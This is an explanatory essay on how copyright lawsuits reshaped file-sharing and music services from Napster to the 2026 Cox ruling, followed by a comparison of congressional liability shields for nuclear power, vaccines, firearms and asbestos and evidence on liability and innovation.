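Shawn Fanning created Napster in 1999. His program sent Napster's servers a list of the music files on each user's computer. Users searched the combined list for a song, and the program then copied it directly from another user's computer. Napster never stored the music, but its index made the copying possible. Bachmann (2007) recounts in *Lesson Spurned* that the labels sued Napster as a "listing service" responsible for the copies.

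The index also distinguished Napster from Sony, which had no further contact with a recorder after selling it. Napster dealt with its users every time they searched, and it could remove a file from the index or block a user. In February 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, because it knew about specific infringing files and had not blocked them. In March a judge ordered the company to keep copyrighted music off its network, and in July it shut the network down to comply. The shutdown shows more directly than most events in the history of asbestos or tobacco that a private lawsuit changed an industry.

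Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 executives, founders and investors about the Napster case. According to a Jotwell review of his article, some of them agreed that Napster was liable but objected that the court's order required its filter to catch 100% of infringing files. Napster would have violated the order even if its filter had caught 99%, so it could not become lawful by taking reasonable care.

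### Systems that were harder to sue

Later companies moved the index onto their users' computers. The software for Kazaa and Grokster used some of the faster machines to list the files on other machines nearby. On Gnutella, the network that LimeWire used, each computer passed searches on to its neighbours. The companies could not see what users were copying, and the networks could keep running if the companies closed. Bachmann adds that some developers encrypted the data and some sold their programs to obscure offshore companies.

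Court rulings were only one reason for these changes. Gnutella appeared in March 2000, after the labels had sued Napster but before any judge had ruled against it. Companies also save money by not running large servers. But the new design had a clear legal advantage, because two federal court rulings in 2003 and 2004 made a company safer if it knew less about its users. The courts ruled in favour of Grokster and StreamCast, another distributor, partly because neither company knew about a particular infringement at a time when it could prevent it.

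The file-sharing service Aimster said it could not tell what its users were sharing because it encrypted their files. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner rejected this defense, treating deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. He also noted that Aimster had shown its users how to infringe copyright.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Grokster and StreamCast, based on what the companies intended rather than on what they could see their users doing. It held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. As evidence of intent, the Court cited that both companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and sold advertising that brought in more money as use of the software grew. The lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself,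 so the Betamax rule still protected companies that did not encourage copying. Grokster closed that November.

A federal judge in New York applied the same reasoning to LimeWire in May 2010. She found that it had marketed its program to people known to share copyrighted recordings and had designed features to help them find those recordings. In October she ordered the company to disable searching, downloading and uploading.

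| System | Where the index was | What the court held against the company | What later systems did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company's servers | It knew about infringing files and could block them | Moved the index to users' computers |
| Aimster | The company's servers, with encrypted transfers | It chose not to know and taught users to infringe | Relied less on encryption as a legal defence |
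| Grokster | Users' computers | It encouraged infringement | Avoided promoting infringement, or had no company behind them |
| LimeWire | Users' computers | It encouraged infringement | Users could move to open systems such as BitTorrent |

BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, which people upload to one another while they are still downloading the rest. Its inventor released it in 2001, before the *Grokster* ruling, as an efficient way to distribute large files, so the ruling did not shape its design. The ruling did make BitTorrent more attractive, because shutting down one software company does not shut down the network. BitTorrent is an open protocol, a published set of technical rules that anyone can use to write a compatible program. The digital rights group EFF (2008), which opposed the labels' campaign, reported that such networks were flourishing independently of any vendor. EFF put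 file sharing at 45% of internet traffic, though some of this was lawful use of BitTorrent.

The suits changed the technology in a way that weakened the labels' position. Napster had one index that a judge could order it to filter. By the time LimeWire closed, filtering the remaining networks would have meant dealing with many programs, websites and users in different countries.

### The suits against users

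The labels at first avoided suing music fans because they feared bad publicity, but they changed course once the networks became difficult to close. On 25 June 2003 their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), announced that it would sue individual users. On 8 September it filed its first 261 suits, against people sharing at least 1,000 copyrighted files. Some defendants settled quickly for a reported $2,500 to $10,000, although a court could have awarded up to $150,000 for a single song.

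By March 2004 the RIAA had sued 1,977 people, or about one for every 18,000 of the roughly 35 million Americans who had been downloading music in early 2003. Even if every case had settled for $10,000, the average cost per downloader would have been less than 60 cents. Someone who shared thousands of songs faced a higher risk, but the suits could deter most people only through publicity, either by making the danger seem greater than it was or by convincing people that copying was wrong.

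The publicity seemed to reduce downloading at first. *The impact of recording industry suits against music file swappers* (Rainie, Madden and colleagues, 2004) reported surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group. The share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% in November and December, and the share who did so on an average day fell from 4% to 1%.

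People who have just heard about the lawsuits may not admit to a telephone interviewer that they download music, so figures from software that monitors people's computers are a useful check. *The state of music downloading and file-sharing online* (Rainie, Madden and colleagues, 2004) compared Pew's results with data from three market research firms, NPD, comScore and Nielsen//NetRatings.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Period | Change |
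|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Internet users who said they downloaded music | Spring to late 2003 | 29% to 14% |
| NPD | People who said they downloaded music from file-sharing services | May to September 2003 | 20% to 11% |
| Nielsen//NetRatings | Traffic to Kazaa's application | Late June to late September 2003 | Down 41% |
| comScore | People running Kazaa | November 2002 to November 2003 | Down 15% |

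Data from the monitored computers confirm that use fell. The comScore figure may look smaller because it covers a full year, including several months before the RIAA's announcement. Nielsen//NetRatings first recorded a decline immediately after the announcement, more than two months before the RIAA sued anyone. School holidays might explain a fall in July, but use was still falling in September, when most students had returned.

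By February 2004, the share of American internet users who told Pew they downloaded music had risen again to 18%, or about 23 million people. A third of those who had given up downloading said the lawsuits were the reason, and 38% of those who still downloaded said the suits had made them do it less. Some people had also changed programs. Kazaa lost more than 5 million users between November 2003 and February 2004, while smaller systems such as BitTorrent and eMule grew.

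Bhattacharjee and three co-authors avoided self-reports by tracking what people shared on Kazaa. Copyright Evidence's *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)*, an entry in a database of copyright research, describes how they followed 2,056 people in 2003 and 2004, chosen from the 6,000 most active users to give an equal spread of musical genres. Users shared less after the legal threats, though plenty of music remained available, and heavy and light sharers reacted differently.

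That result matters more to the labels' aims than the number of people who stopped. A downloader needs only one other user with the song. If 1,000 people share a song and 900 of them stop, the song may take longer to download, but it is still free. The sample consisted of very active users, so it doesn't show how a typical user behaved, but active users supplied much of the music.

Bachmann used a later Pew survey, from January and February 2005, to check whether the effect had lasted. He concluded that file-sharing networks had grown steadily more popular since the 2003 drop and that the lawsuits had left their users largely unimpressed. His evidence on why people stopped downloading is thin because only 142 people answered that question.

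Other results from Pew's 2005 research make the recovery look less complete. TV Technology's *File-sharing downloads down, paid song downloads up* reports that the share of music downloaders who used file-sharing networks fell from 31% in February 2004 to 21% a year later, while the share who used paid services doubled from 17% to 34%. So part of the growth in downloading after 2003 was legal. The true file-sharing figure may have been higher than 21%, however. According to TWICE, Pew warned that the stigma of unauthorised copying might make people less willing to report it.

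The suits against users probably caused a large drop in file sharing that lasted for months, and may have moved some people permanently to paid services. They did not make free music hard to find. The RIAA stopped filing large numbers of new suits against users in 2008.

### Suing the investors

The labels also sued Napster's investors, including Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had backed the company in 2000. According to StrictlyVC's *Hummer Winblad Reboots* (2015), the long lawsuit and the collapse of the technology market seemed for a time to threaten the firm's survival.

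Shareholders normally risk only the money they invest, but the labels argued that Napster's investors were liable for its infringement because they had effectively controlled the company. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) reports that federal courts refused to dismiss these claims and that the investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for a combined sum that one lawyer put in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

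Suing investors partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because they may have far more to lose than a start-up does. The threat of a suit can stop a company from raising money. It can also stop lawful companies from raising money, because an investor may not be able to tell in advance whether a court will find a company liable.

*Copyright and Innovation* (Carrier, 2013) recounts what several founders said in interviews about their dealings with the record labels. One had built a service to comply with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, attracted interest from leading venture capital firms, and offered the labels a blank cheque, but said the labels "just wanted us dead." Another said the service could block nearly all the files the labels complained about, but the labels demanded that none of their music be available. Some described personal threats, including a remark that a founder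 would not be able to pay for his children's college education.

Large potential statutory damages made these threats credible. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube over 160,000 works, YouTube and its owner, Google, faced up to $24 billion in damages. Google could afford to defend the case, but as the Jotwell review points out, a small start-up is more likely to fold. High damages can therefore favour large technology companies over small ones, even when the small ones have an equally good defence.

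### Did the suits reduce innovation?

Carrier concluded that the Napster litigation had deprived the industry of new products, venture capital and licensing deals. Steven Marks, a senior executive and lawyer at the RIAA, disagreed in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*. He pointed out that more than 500 licensed music services existed by 2013, ten times as many as a decade earlier. American revenue from digital music had grown from under $200 million to over $4 billion in nine years.

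Marks also argues that investment survived the lawsuits. A group of venture capitalists had warned the Supreme Court that a ruling against Grokster would be devastating for new products. After the ruling, media and entertainment companies' share of all venture capital rose from 4.6% to 7.1%, and investors put more than $1 billion into music companies in 2011 and 2012. He adds that some of Carrier's "innovators" ran companies that courts had found to be encouraging infringement.

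Carrier replied that the media and entertainment category was far too broad, since it included televisions, games and sports facilities, and that the investment in 2011 and 2012 came after what he calls the "lost decade" that followed Napster. He is right on both points. The dollar figures Marks cites for the broad category also show more modest growth, from $1.41 billion in 2004 to $1.97 billion in 2012, or 40% over eight years before adjusting for inflation.

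But Carrier's evidence cannot show how much investment the lawsuits prevented. Lerner and Rafert note that all venture investment fell by almost 90% between 2000 and 2002, mainly because internet and telecommunications shares had collapsed, so investors would have put less money into digital music even if Napster had won. Founders whose companies failed also have a reason to blame the labels. Of Carrier's 31 interviewees, 28 confirmed or lightly corrected their quotations, but a founder who is quoted accurately can still be mistaken about why the company failed. The interviews are more convincing about how the labels pressured start-ups, particularly because some record executives gave similar accounts.

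The two also disagree about what would have happened if Napster had won. Marks finds it hard to imagine a company paying for licences after a court had said it did not need them. Carrier's interviewees, including people from the labels, thought that losing would have forced the labels to make a deal. Napster and the labels had already discussed one with an upfront payment and monthly fees for each user. A victory would have weakened Napster's reasons to pay, as Marks argues, but the labels would have had a strong reason to offer cheap licences, and a deal could have given Napster better recordings and an end to the fighting. The labels would probably have made a deal earlier, on worse terms for them.

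Picker considers it settled that copyright affects innovation. He thinks the useful question is which rules strike the best balance, and he criticises Carrier for saying little about how to write them. Carrier answers that the labels would exploit any flexible standard to prolong lawsuits, and proposes starting with lower statutory damages and less personal liability.

### Venture capital after the Cablevision ruling

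Lerner and Rafert used a case that a technology company won to test how copyright liability affects investment. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored each customer's programmes on the company's servers instead of in the customer's home. Television and film companies sued, and in March 2007 they won. In August 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, unexpectedly reversed the decision. This was good news for any start-up whose customers might store copyrighted files on its servers, and storing customers' files is a large part of cloud computing.

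Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in cloud companies in the United States with that in the European Union, where the ruling did not apply. They looked at the ten quarters before the ruling and the ten quarters starting with the one in which it was issued.

| | Average per quarter before | Average per quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +41% |
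| European Union | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +27% |

The study's main analysis uses cloud computing's share of all venture investment in information technology, so that a general boom or slump does not distort the result. That share rose by 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe. The study attributes the difference to the American ruling together with unfavourable French and German ones. It estimates that the American ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years.

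These estimates are larger than the actual increase in investment in American cloud companies, which was about $537 million from the first period to the second. They are larger because they are calculated on the assumption that investment would have fallen without the ruling. That is plausible, as the period included the financial crisis, but for the top estimate to be right, investment would have had to fall by more than half without the ruling.

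Several checks suggest the effect was real. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected in the two days around the appeal ruling. Investment increased most clearly in companies that store customers' files and did not change significantly in those that sell ready-made software, which face less risk from copyright suits. It also rose more in the states where the ruling was binding. Internet companies in general showed no similar increase.

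The European comparison is weaker. European investment averaged $7 million a quarter, so one or two deals could change the average considerably. The evidence from France is especially thin, because French cloud companies had received no venture capital in the nearly three years before the French ruling. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they could not measure investment by large companies or the effect on new films and music, so they cannot say whether the ruling benefited society overall.

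The study's funding is another reason for some caution. Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association paid for the first version. Its members included Google and Microsoft, which benefit from narrower copyright liability. The 2015 version lists the same association as a funder, along with Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. The study's checks on its results make the direction of the effect believable, but the dollar amounts are much less certain. If investors responded to a favourable ruling in 2008, they probably also responded to unfavourable ones in 2001 and 2005, as Carrier's interviewees said.

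### Licensed music on the labels' terms

Paid services grew while the labels were suing their unlicensed competitors. Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003 and made it available to Windows users that October. The same month, the software company Roxio, which had bought Napster's name, relaunched Napster as a paid service. By March 2004, more than 11 million Americans a month were visiting the six leading online music services, according to Rainie and colleagues. Subscription streaming later became the main way people listened to recorded music.

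The lawsuits helped paid music services by closing some of their free competitors and reminding people that copying was illegal. But free music was still easy to find, so a service also had to be good enough that people would pay for it. The labels had been slow to offer one. When they first planned to sell music online, they wanted $3.25 a track, whereas Apple sold songs for 99 cents.

The lawsuits gave the labels control over who could enter the market. After Napster lost, a new service offering current popular music needed a licence from each major label, and any one of them could refuse. Carrier's interviewees said the labels demanded advances and guaranteed payments so large that they "killed virtually every company", and raised their demands when a service became profitable. These are complaints from one side of a negotiation, but such terms are easier for a company the size of Apple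 to accept than for a start-up. The major labels also obtained shares in Spotify, the largest streaming service, as part of their early deals with it.

The litigation therefore affected the industry's structure more than it affected copying. The labels still owned recorded music and controlled access to it, while licensed technology companies replaced both record shops and unlicensed start-ups. The lawsuits may also have slowed the industry. One founder told Carrier that his company had been "Spotify five years ago" before the labels sued. Nobody can know whether it would have succeeded, but his account suggests that the technology for legal streaming was ready before the labels were ready to license their music for it.

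The labels' victory did not restore their old income. Rainie and colleagues cite RIAA figures showing that CD sales fell from $13.2 billion in 2000 to $11.2 billion in 2003. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) puts the whole American recorded music industry at $17.7 billion, well below the 2000 figure after inflation. Some of that loss came from selling single songs instead of whole albums, which licensed services also allowed.

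### *Cox* and the limits of secondary liability

With fewer software companies left to sue, the labels turned to internet providers, which every file sharer still needed. A provider such as Cox has far more money than Napster did, and it can disconnect a customer. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the labels relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees, while it disconnected people who did not pay their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit later ordered the damages recalculated but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement.

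On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding, though the justices did so for different reasons. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, limited contributory infringement to companies that induce copying or sell a service tailored to it, so knowing about infringement is not enough. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains that the Court borrowed, as it often does, from patent law, where the statute sets out similar categories. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have left room for other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

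The ruling greatly reduces the pressure on providers to disconnect customers whom copyright owners accuse of copying. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that it is also likely to affect a similar suit in which music companies seek up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

Grokster and LimeWire would probably still lose under the new rule in *Cox*, because both encouraged copying. Napster's case would be closer, because the 2001 court relied heavily on what Napster knew. The labels would now have to show that Napster had induced infringement or tailored its service to it. They could also use vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from infringement it has the power to stop. The 2001 court accepted that theory too, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it in *Cox*. *Cox* also does not protect a company that makes unlawful copies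 itself, as the labels allege in their suits against AI music companies.

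## When have legislatures shielded an industry from lawsuits?

In *Cox*, the Supreme Court protected internet providers by reading copyright law narrowly. An industry can also ask legislators for a liability shield, which can bar claims that courts would otherwise allow. Congress passed shields for nuclear power in 1957, childhood vaccines in 1986 and firearms in 2005. In 2006 the Senate blocked one for companies facing asbestos claims, although those companies had paid far more in lawsuits than the other three industries.

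### Nuclear power

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but a bad accident could cost more than any of them owned. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated the worst case at about 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. Industry spokesmen told Congress that their companies would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

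Congress shielded the nuclear power industry with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total that victims of one accident could recover at $560 million. Private insurance covered the first $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. These limits were crucial to the start of commercial nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

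Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners. For an accident at a large reactor, the money would now come from these sources:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
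| Surcharge | The same owners, another 5% | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Congress would decide whether victims received anything above that total. Owners would start paying into the second layer only after an accident, and would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

The Price-Anderson Act channels all claims to the reactor's owner, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court accepted this as a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits, partly because Congress had committed itself to act if damages exceeded the Act's cap on liability.

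No accident has yet required payments from the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million in today's dollars. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The American liability cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

The shield changes owners' incentives to prevent accidents. Because owners share the second layer equally, a company with one reactor would owe the same premium whether the meltdown was its own or a competitor's. If the meltdown was its own, it would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason to be careful, but it would pay about 1% of the public's losses beyond the first $500 million. The shared premium also gives every owner a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

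Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurance made the nuclear industry safer. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants. The utilities' own mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. The institute once took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the industry founded the institute only after Three Mile Island, 22 years after the Act, when it also feared new regulation and the loss of public trust. Trout counts both fears among the reasons the inspections worked, so insurance deserves only part of the credit.

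Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the primary policy for a site with one reactor cost about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the $500 million it covers. Congress first passed the cap for ten years, and in 2024 extended it through 2065. The industry still considers it a condition for building any new reactor.

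### Vaccines

Vaccine makers asked for protection after the lawsuits had begun. In the early 1980s, television programmes alarmed parents about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP. Justice Scalia's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) reports that DTP makers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

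*Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, adds that the remaining vaccine makers raised their prices. Meanwhile, parents who believed vaccines had injured their children were campaigning for compensation. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave something to both the makers and the parents.

A family now files a petition against the federal health secretary, and a special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides it. The system is no-fault, so the family need not show that the maker was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after vaccination, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that for other injuries, the family needs a plausible medical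 theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The programme usually pays the family's lawyers even if the claim fails.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose for each disease it prevents. A family unhappy with the result can still sue the maker, but only after going through the programme and only on limited grounds.

*Bruesewitz* greatly narrowed those grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents claimed that a DTP vaccine had caused her seizures and that the maker could have sold a safer design. The Act protects makers from claims over "unavoidable" side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, read this to bar every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. She thought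 the ruling left nobody to ensure that makers improved their vaccines as science advanced.

Her concern is reasonable because, as with the charge on cigarettes, a company pays the same tax on a safer vaccine as on a riskier one. But during the 1990s, after Congress passed the shield, American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects. Federal approval and official recommendations evidently created some pressure for safer vaccines. The earlier lawsuits may also have encouraged the research, so the switch does not show that makers would have developed the new vaccine without them.

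KFF reports that by September 2025 the programme had decided 25,026 petitions and found 48% eligible for compensation. It had made 12,409 payments totalling $4.89 billion, an average of about $394,000. From 2006 to 2024, the programme found about two petitions eligible for every million doses distributed. Cases wait a long time because Congress allowed only eight special masters. Congress has also never raised the $250,000 limit on payments for a death, which it set in the 1980s. Bills to fix both problems have not advanced.

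Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, has been trying to change the programme since 2025. He calls it a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", a claim he has made without evidence, according to KFF. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. Kennedy said that doctors who departed from the new recommendations would lose their protection from lawsuits. A federal court suspended the recommendations in March.

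The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that the shield covers only vaccines on the official table, and that the CDC's recommendations determine which new vaccines are added. If Kennedy removed the flu vaccine from the table, people who blamed it for an injury could sue the maker directly, and the maker might still owe the tax. It is unclear whether the law lets him remove a vaccine, and he had not tried to by May. The government appealed the March ruling, and in October the appeals judges questioned the legal basis for part of that ruling, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

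Kennedy could also weaken the shield by adding injuries to the table, so a company relying on a shield of this kind depends on the officials who run it. Kennedy's allies have proposed adding as many as 300 injuries, and he wants to include autism, although no credible evidence shows that vaccines cause it. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for about 12,000 more payments at the past average, and far more American children than that have an autism diagnosis. In October 2026 Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, including a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

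### Firearms

The gun industry won broader protection and gave victims no fund in return. Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers, encouraged by the states' success against tobacco. The cities and counties claimed the companies supplied dealers they knew were selling to criminals, and sought money for policing and medical care. Courts dismissed many of these suits, but defending them was expensive for fairly small companies.

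One gun maker, Smith & Wesson, tried to settle in March 2000 by agreeing with the Clinton administration to fit locks to its handguns and supervise its dealers more closely. Gun owners boycotted the company. In 2001 its British parent sold it for $15 million, having paid about $112 million for it in 1987. The boycott gave gun makers a strong reason to stay united, whereas Liggett's defection had weakened the other cigarette companies.

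Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005, by 65 votes to 31 in the Senate and 283 to 144 in the House. The Act bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over harm caused by someone else's criminal use of their products, and it required courts to dismiss such suits that were already pending. Supporters argued that a company should not pay for a stranger's crime and that the suits attempted to impose gun control without a vote. The Defense Department also backed the bill, because the same industry supplied the armed forces.

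The Act has several exceptions. People can still sue over a gun that malfunctions, or sue a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation helped cause the injury. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury awarded nearly $6 million to two police officers shot with a gun that a shop had sold to an obvious stand-in for the real buyer.

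Families of victims of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the exception for violations of marketing laws to sue Remington, claiming it had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by advertising its rifle for violent, military-style use. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019) the Connecticut Supreme Court let the claim proceed, and in 2022 Remington's insurers settled with nine families for $73 million. In 2021 New York widened the exception's reach by requiring gun companies to take reasonable precautions against illegal sales. A company that broke this law could lose its federal protection. Several other states passed similar laws, and a federal appeals court upheld New York's in July 2025.

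The Supreme Court had limited the same exception a month earlier. Mexico had sued American gun makers for $10 billion, claiming that they helped dealers supply drug cartels. It said the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a unanimous Court ruled that the shield applied because Mexico had not shown that the makers took part in any particular illegal sale. Plaintiffs have a better chance under a state law that sets specific duties than with a general claim that a company ignored what its customers were doing.

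### The asbestos fund

When the Supreme Court rejected Fibreboard's class settlement in 1999, Justice Souter wrote that asbestos litigation "calls for national legislation". The most serious attempt, a bill Senator Arlen Specter introduced in 2005, would have moved almost all asbestos claims out of the courts and into a federal trust fund (Rappaport, *Asbestos Litigation*, 2005). The fund would have paid between $25,000 for a mild impairment and $1.1 million for mesothelioma.

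The fund was meant to raise $140 billion, with $90 billion from companies that had sold or used asbestos, $46 billion from their insurers, and about $4 billion from existing bankruptcy trusts. Rappaport cites estimates that asbestos litigation had already cost $54 billion and might eventually cost $200 billion, with 43% reaching the claimants. On those figures, claimants would receive about $63 billion of the roughly $146 billion still to be spent on litigation. A fully funded trust could have paid them roughly twice as much at a similar cost to the companies, because it would spend far less on lawyers. The bill capped claimants' legal fees at 5% of each payment.

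Claimants had received small payments from the bankruptcy trusts, so they had good reason to doubt that the fund would have enough money. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that an earlier version of the fund would cost about $140 billion, which left no margin for error, and opponents cited an economic consultancy's estimate of $300 billion or more. If the fund ran short, it would close and people could sue again. That protected claimants but removed much of the certainty companies were paying for. One business lobbyist said that "the market can accept a high price tag if it's getting certainty." Defendants wanted a guarantee that the fund would last at least seven and a half years, but Specter refused.

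The companies also disagreed about who should pay. The bill set each company's share by its past asbestos payments and its 2002 revenue. The largest would pay $27.5 million a year for up to 30 years, or at most $825 million in all. A company expecting $2 billion in future claims would gain, while a company of the same size that had already resolved most of its claims could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers did not know their shares, because a commission would divide the $46 billion among them later.

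Supporters and opponents also disagreed about how much to pay smokers. A smoker with lung cancer and asbestosis would have received $600,000, while someone with the same diseases who had never smoked would have received $1.1 million. Supporters argued that claims from smokers could otherwise use up the fund. Opponents answered that many of the most heavily exposed workers had smoked, and that asbestos and tobacco together may cause far more cancer than the sum of their separate risks.

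In February 2006 Senator John Ensign objected that the bill broke a limit on long-term federal spending. Under the bill, the government would not have to pay, but many senators expected Congress to rescue the fund if it ran out of money. Supporters needed 60 votes to set the objection aside and got 58. Labour unions, trial lawyers, some insurers, smaller defendants and conservatives worried about its cost had all opposed the bill.

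Companies still got some relief elsewhere. Texas, Ohio, Florida and other states passed laws that stopped or delayed claims by people who were not yet ill, and companies could still use section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. These alternatives made a national deal less urgent for the companies that could use them.

### What made a rescue likely

Four conditions might explain why three of these industries won protection and the asbestos companies did not.

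| | Nuclear power | Vaccines | Firearms | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government wanted the product | Yes | Yes | For the army and police | No |
| Credible threat to leave the market | Yes | Yes, some makers had left | Weak | None that mattered |
| Few, united firms | Mostly | Yes | Many, but united | Thousands, divided |
| Weak opposition | Yes | Mostly | No, but outvoted | No |
| What victims got | Insured payments up to a cap | A no-fault fund | No fund | A fund, had the bill passed |

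Legislatures seem more likely to shield an industry when they want its product and fear losing it. Congress protected vaccine makers because children might otherwise have gone without vaccines. Asbestos companies could not threaten a similar shortage, because the country had almost stopped using asbestos and most of the claims concerned sales from decades earlier. They could warn of bankruptcies and lost jobs, but closing a factory would not prevent any of the claims.

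An industry can win protection from lawsuits without a convincing threat to leave, as gun makers did. They had millions of loyal customers who voted, and the protection mostly harmed future victims, who could not yet organise. Cigarette companies were few and mostly united, but they failed to win protection in 1998, when public health groups strongly opposed it.

Opposition also depends on whether people already have claims. In 1957 no American had been hurt in a commercial reactor accident, so no victims had lawyers to defend their rights. The asbestos bill would have cancelled hundreds of thousands of pending claims, and each claimant could compare the fund's offer with a case already in progress. Four examples are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly since the same industries tend to meet several of them. But an industry probably has a better chance of getting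 protection from lawsuits if it asks before many people have been hurt.

### What took the place of lawsuits

How a shield affects safety depends on what replaces the lawsuits. Reactor owners still pay for some of the harm, and federal inspectors can shut down a plant. Vaccine makers face federal approval and monitoring, though what they pay into the fund does not depend on how careful they are. Congress removed most lawsuits against the gun industry without adding a safety regulator, and in the 1970s it had barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating firearms. That leaves mainly state laws and the lawsuits allowed by the Act's exceptions.

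Protecting companies from lawsuits can leave victims with very little, even when there is a compensation fund. In 2005, Congress shielded companies that supply vaccines and drugs in a public health emergency and set up a separate compensation programme. Health department officials, not judges, decide the claims. Claimants cannot appeal to a court, and the programme does not pay for their lawyers. KFF reports that by March 2026 the programme had decided 6,827 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible, or 1.4%. It had paid about $13 million in total since 2010, including about $10 million to three people.

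Part of the difference is that the emergency programme requires stronger proof of a serious injury and has no table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, the health department planned to propose a table in November 2026, almost six years after the first Americans received the vaccines. A table could make it much easier for people with a listed injury to be paid.

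## Does the fear of being sued make firms safer, or less inventive?

Few economists have tested whether the fear of being sued makes firms less inventive. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found only two large statistical studies, one of them by Galasso and Luo, and both linked higher liability to more innovation. Companies that want protection from lawsuits often argue that the fear of being sued stops them from developing new products. The business scholar Michael Porter agreed in a 1990 book on more than 100 industries, calling American product liability so extreme and uncertain that it held back innovation.

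*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined how research spending by large American manufacturers in the 1980s varied with their spending on liability insurance. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability raised research intensity (research spending as a share of sales) by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims over defective designs. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research intensity.

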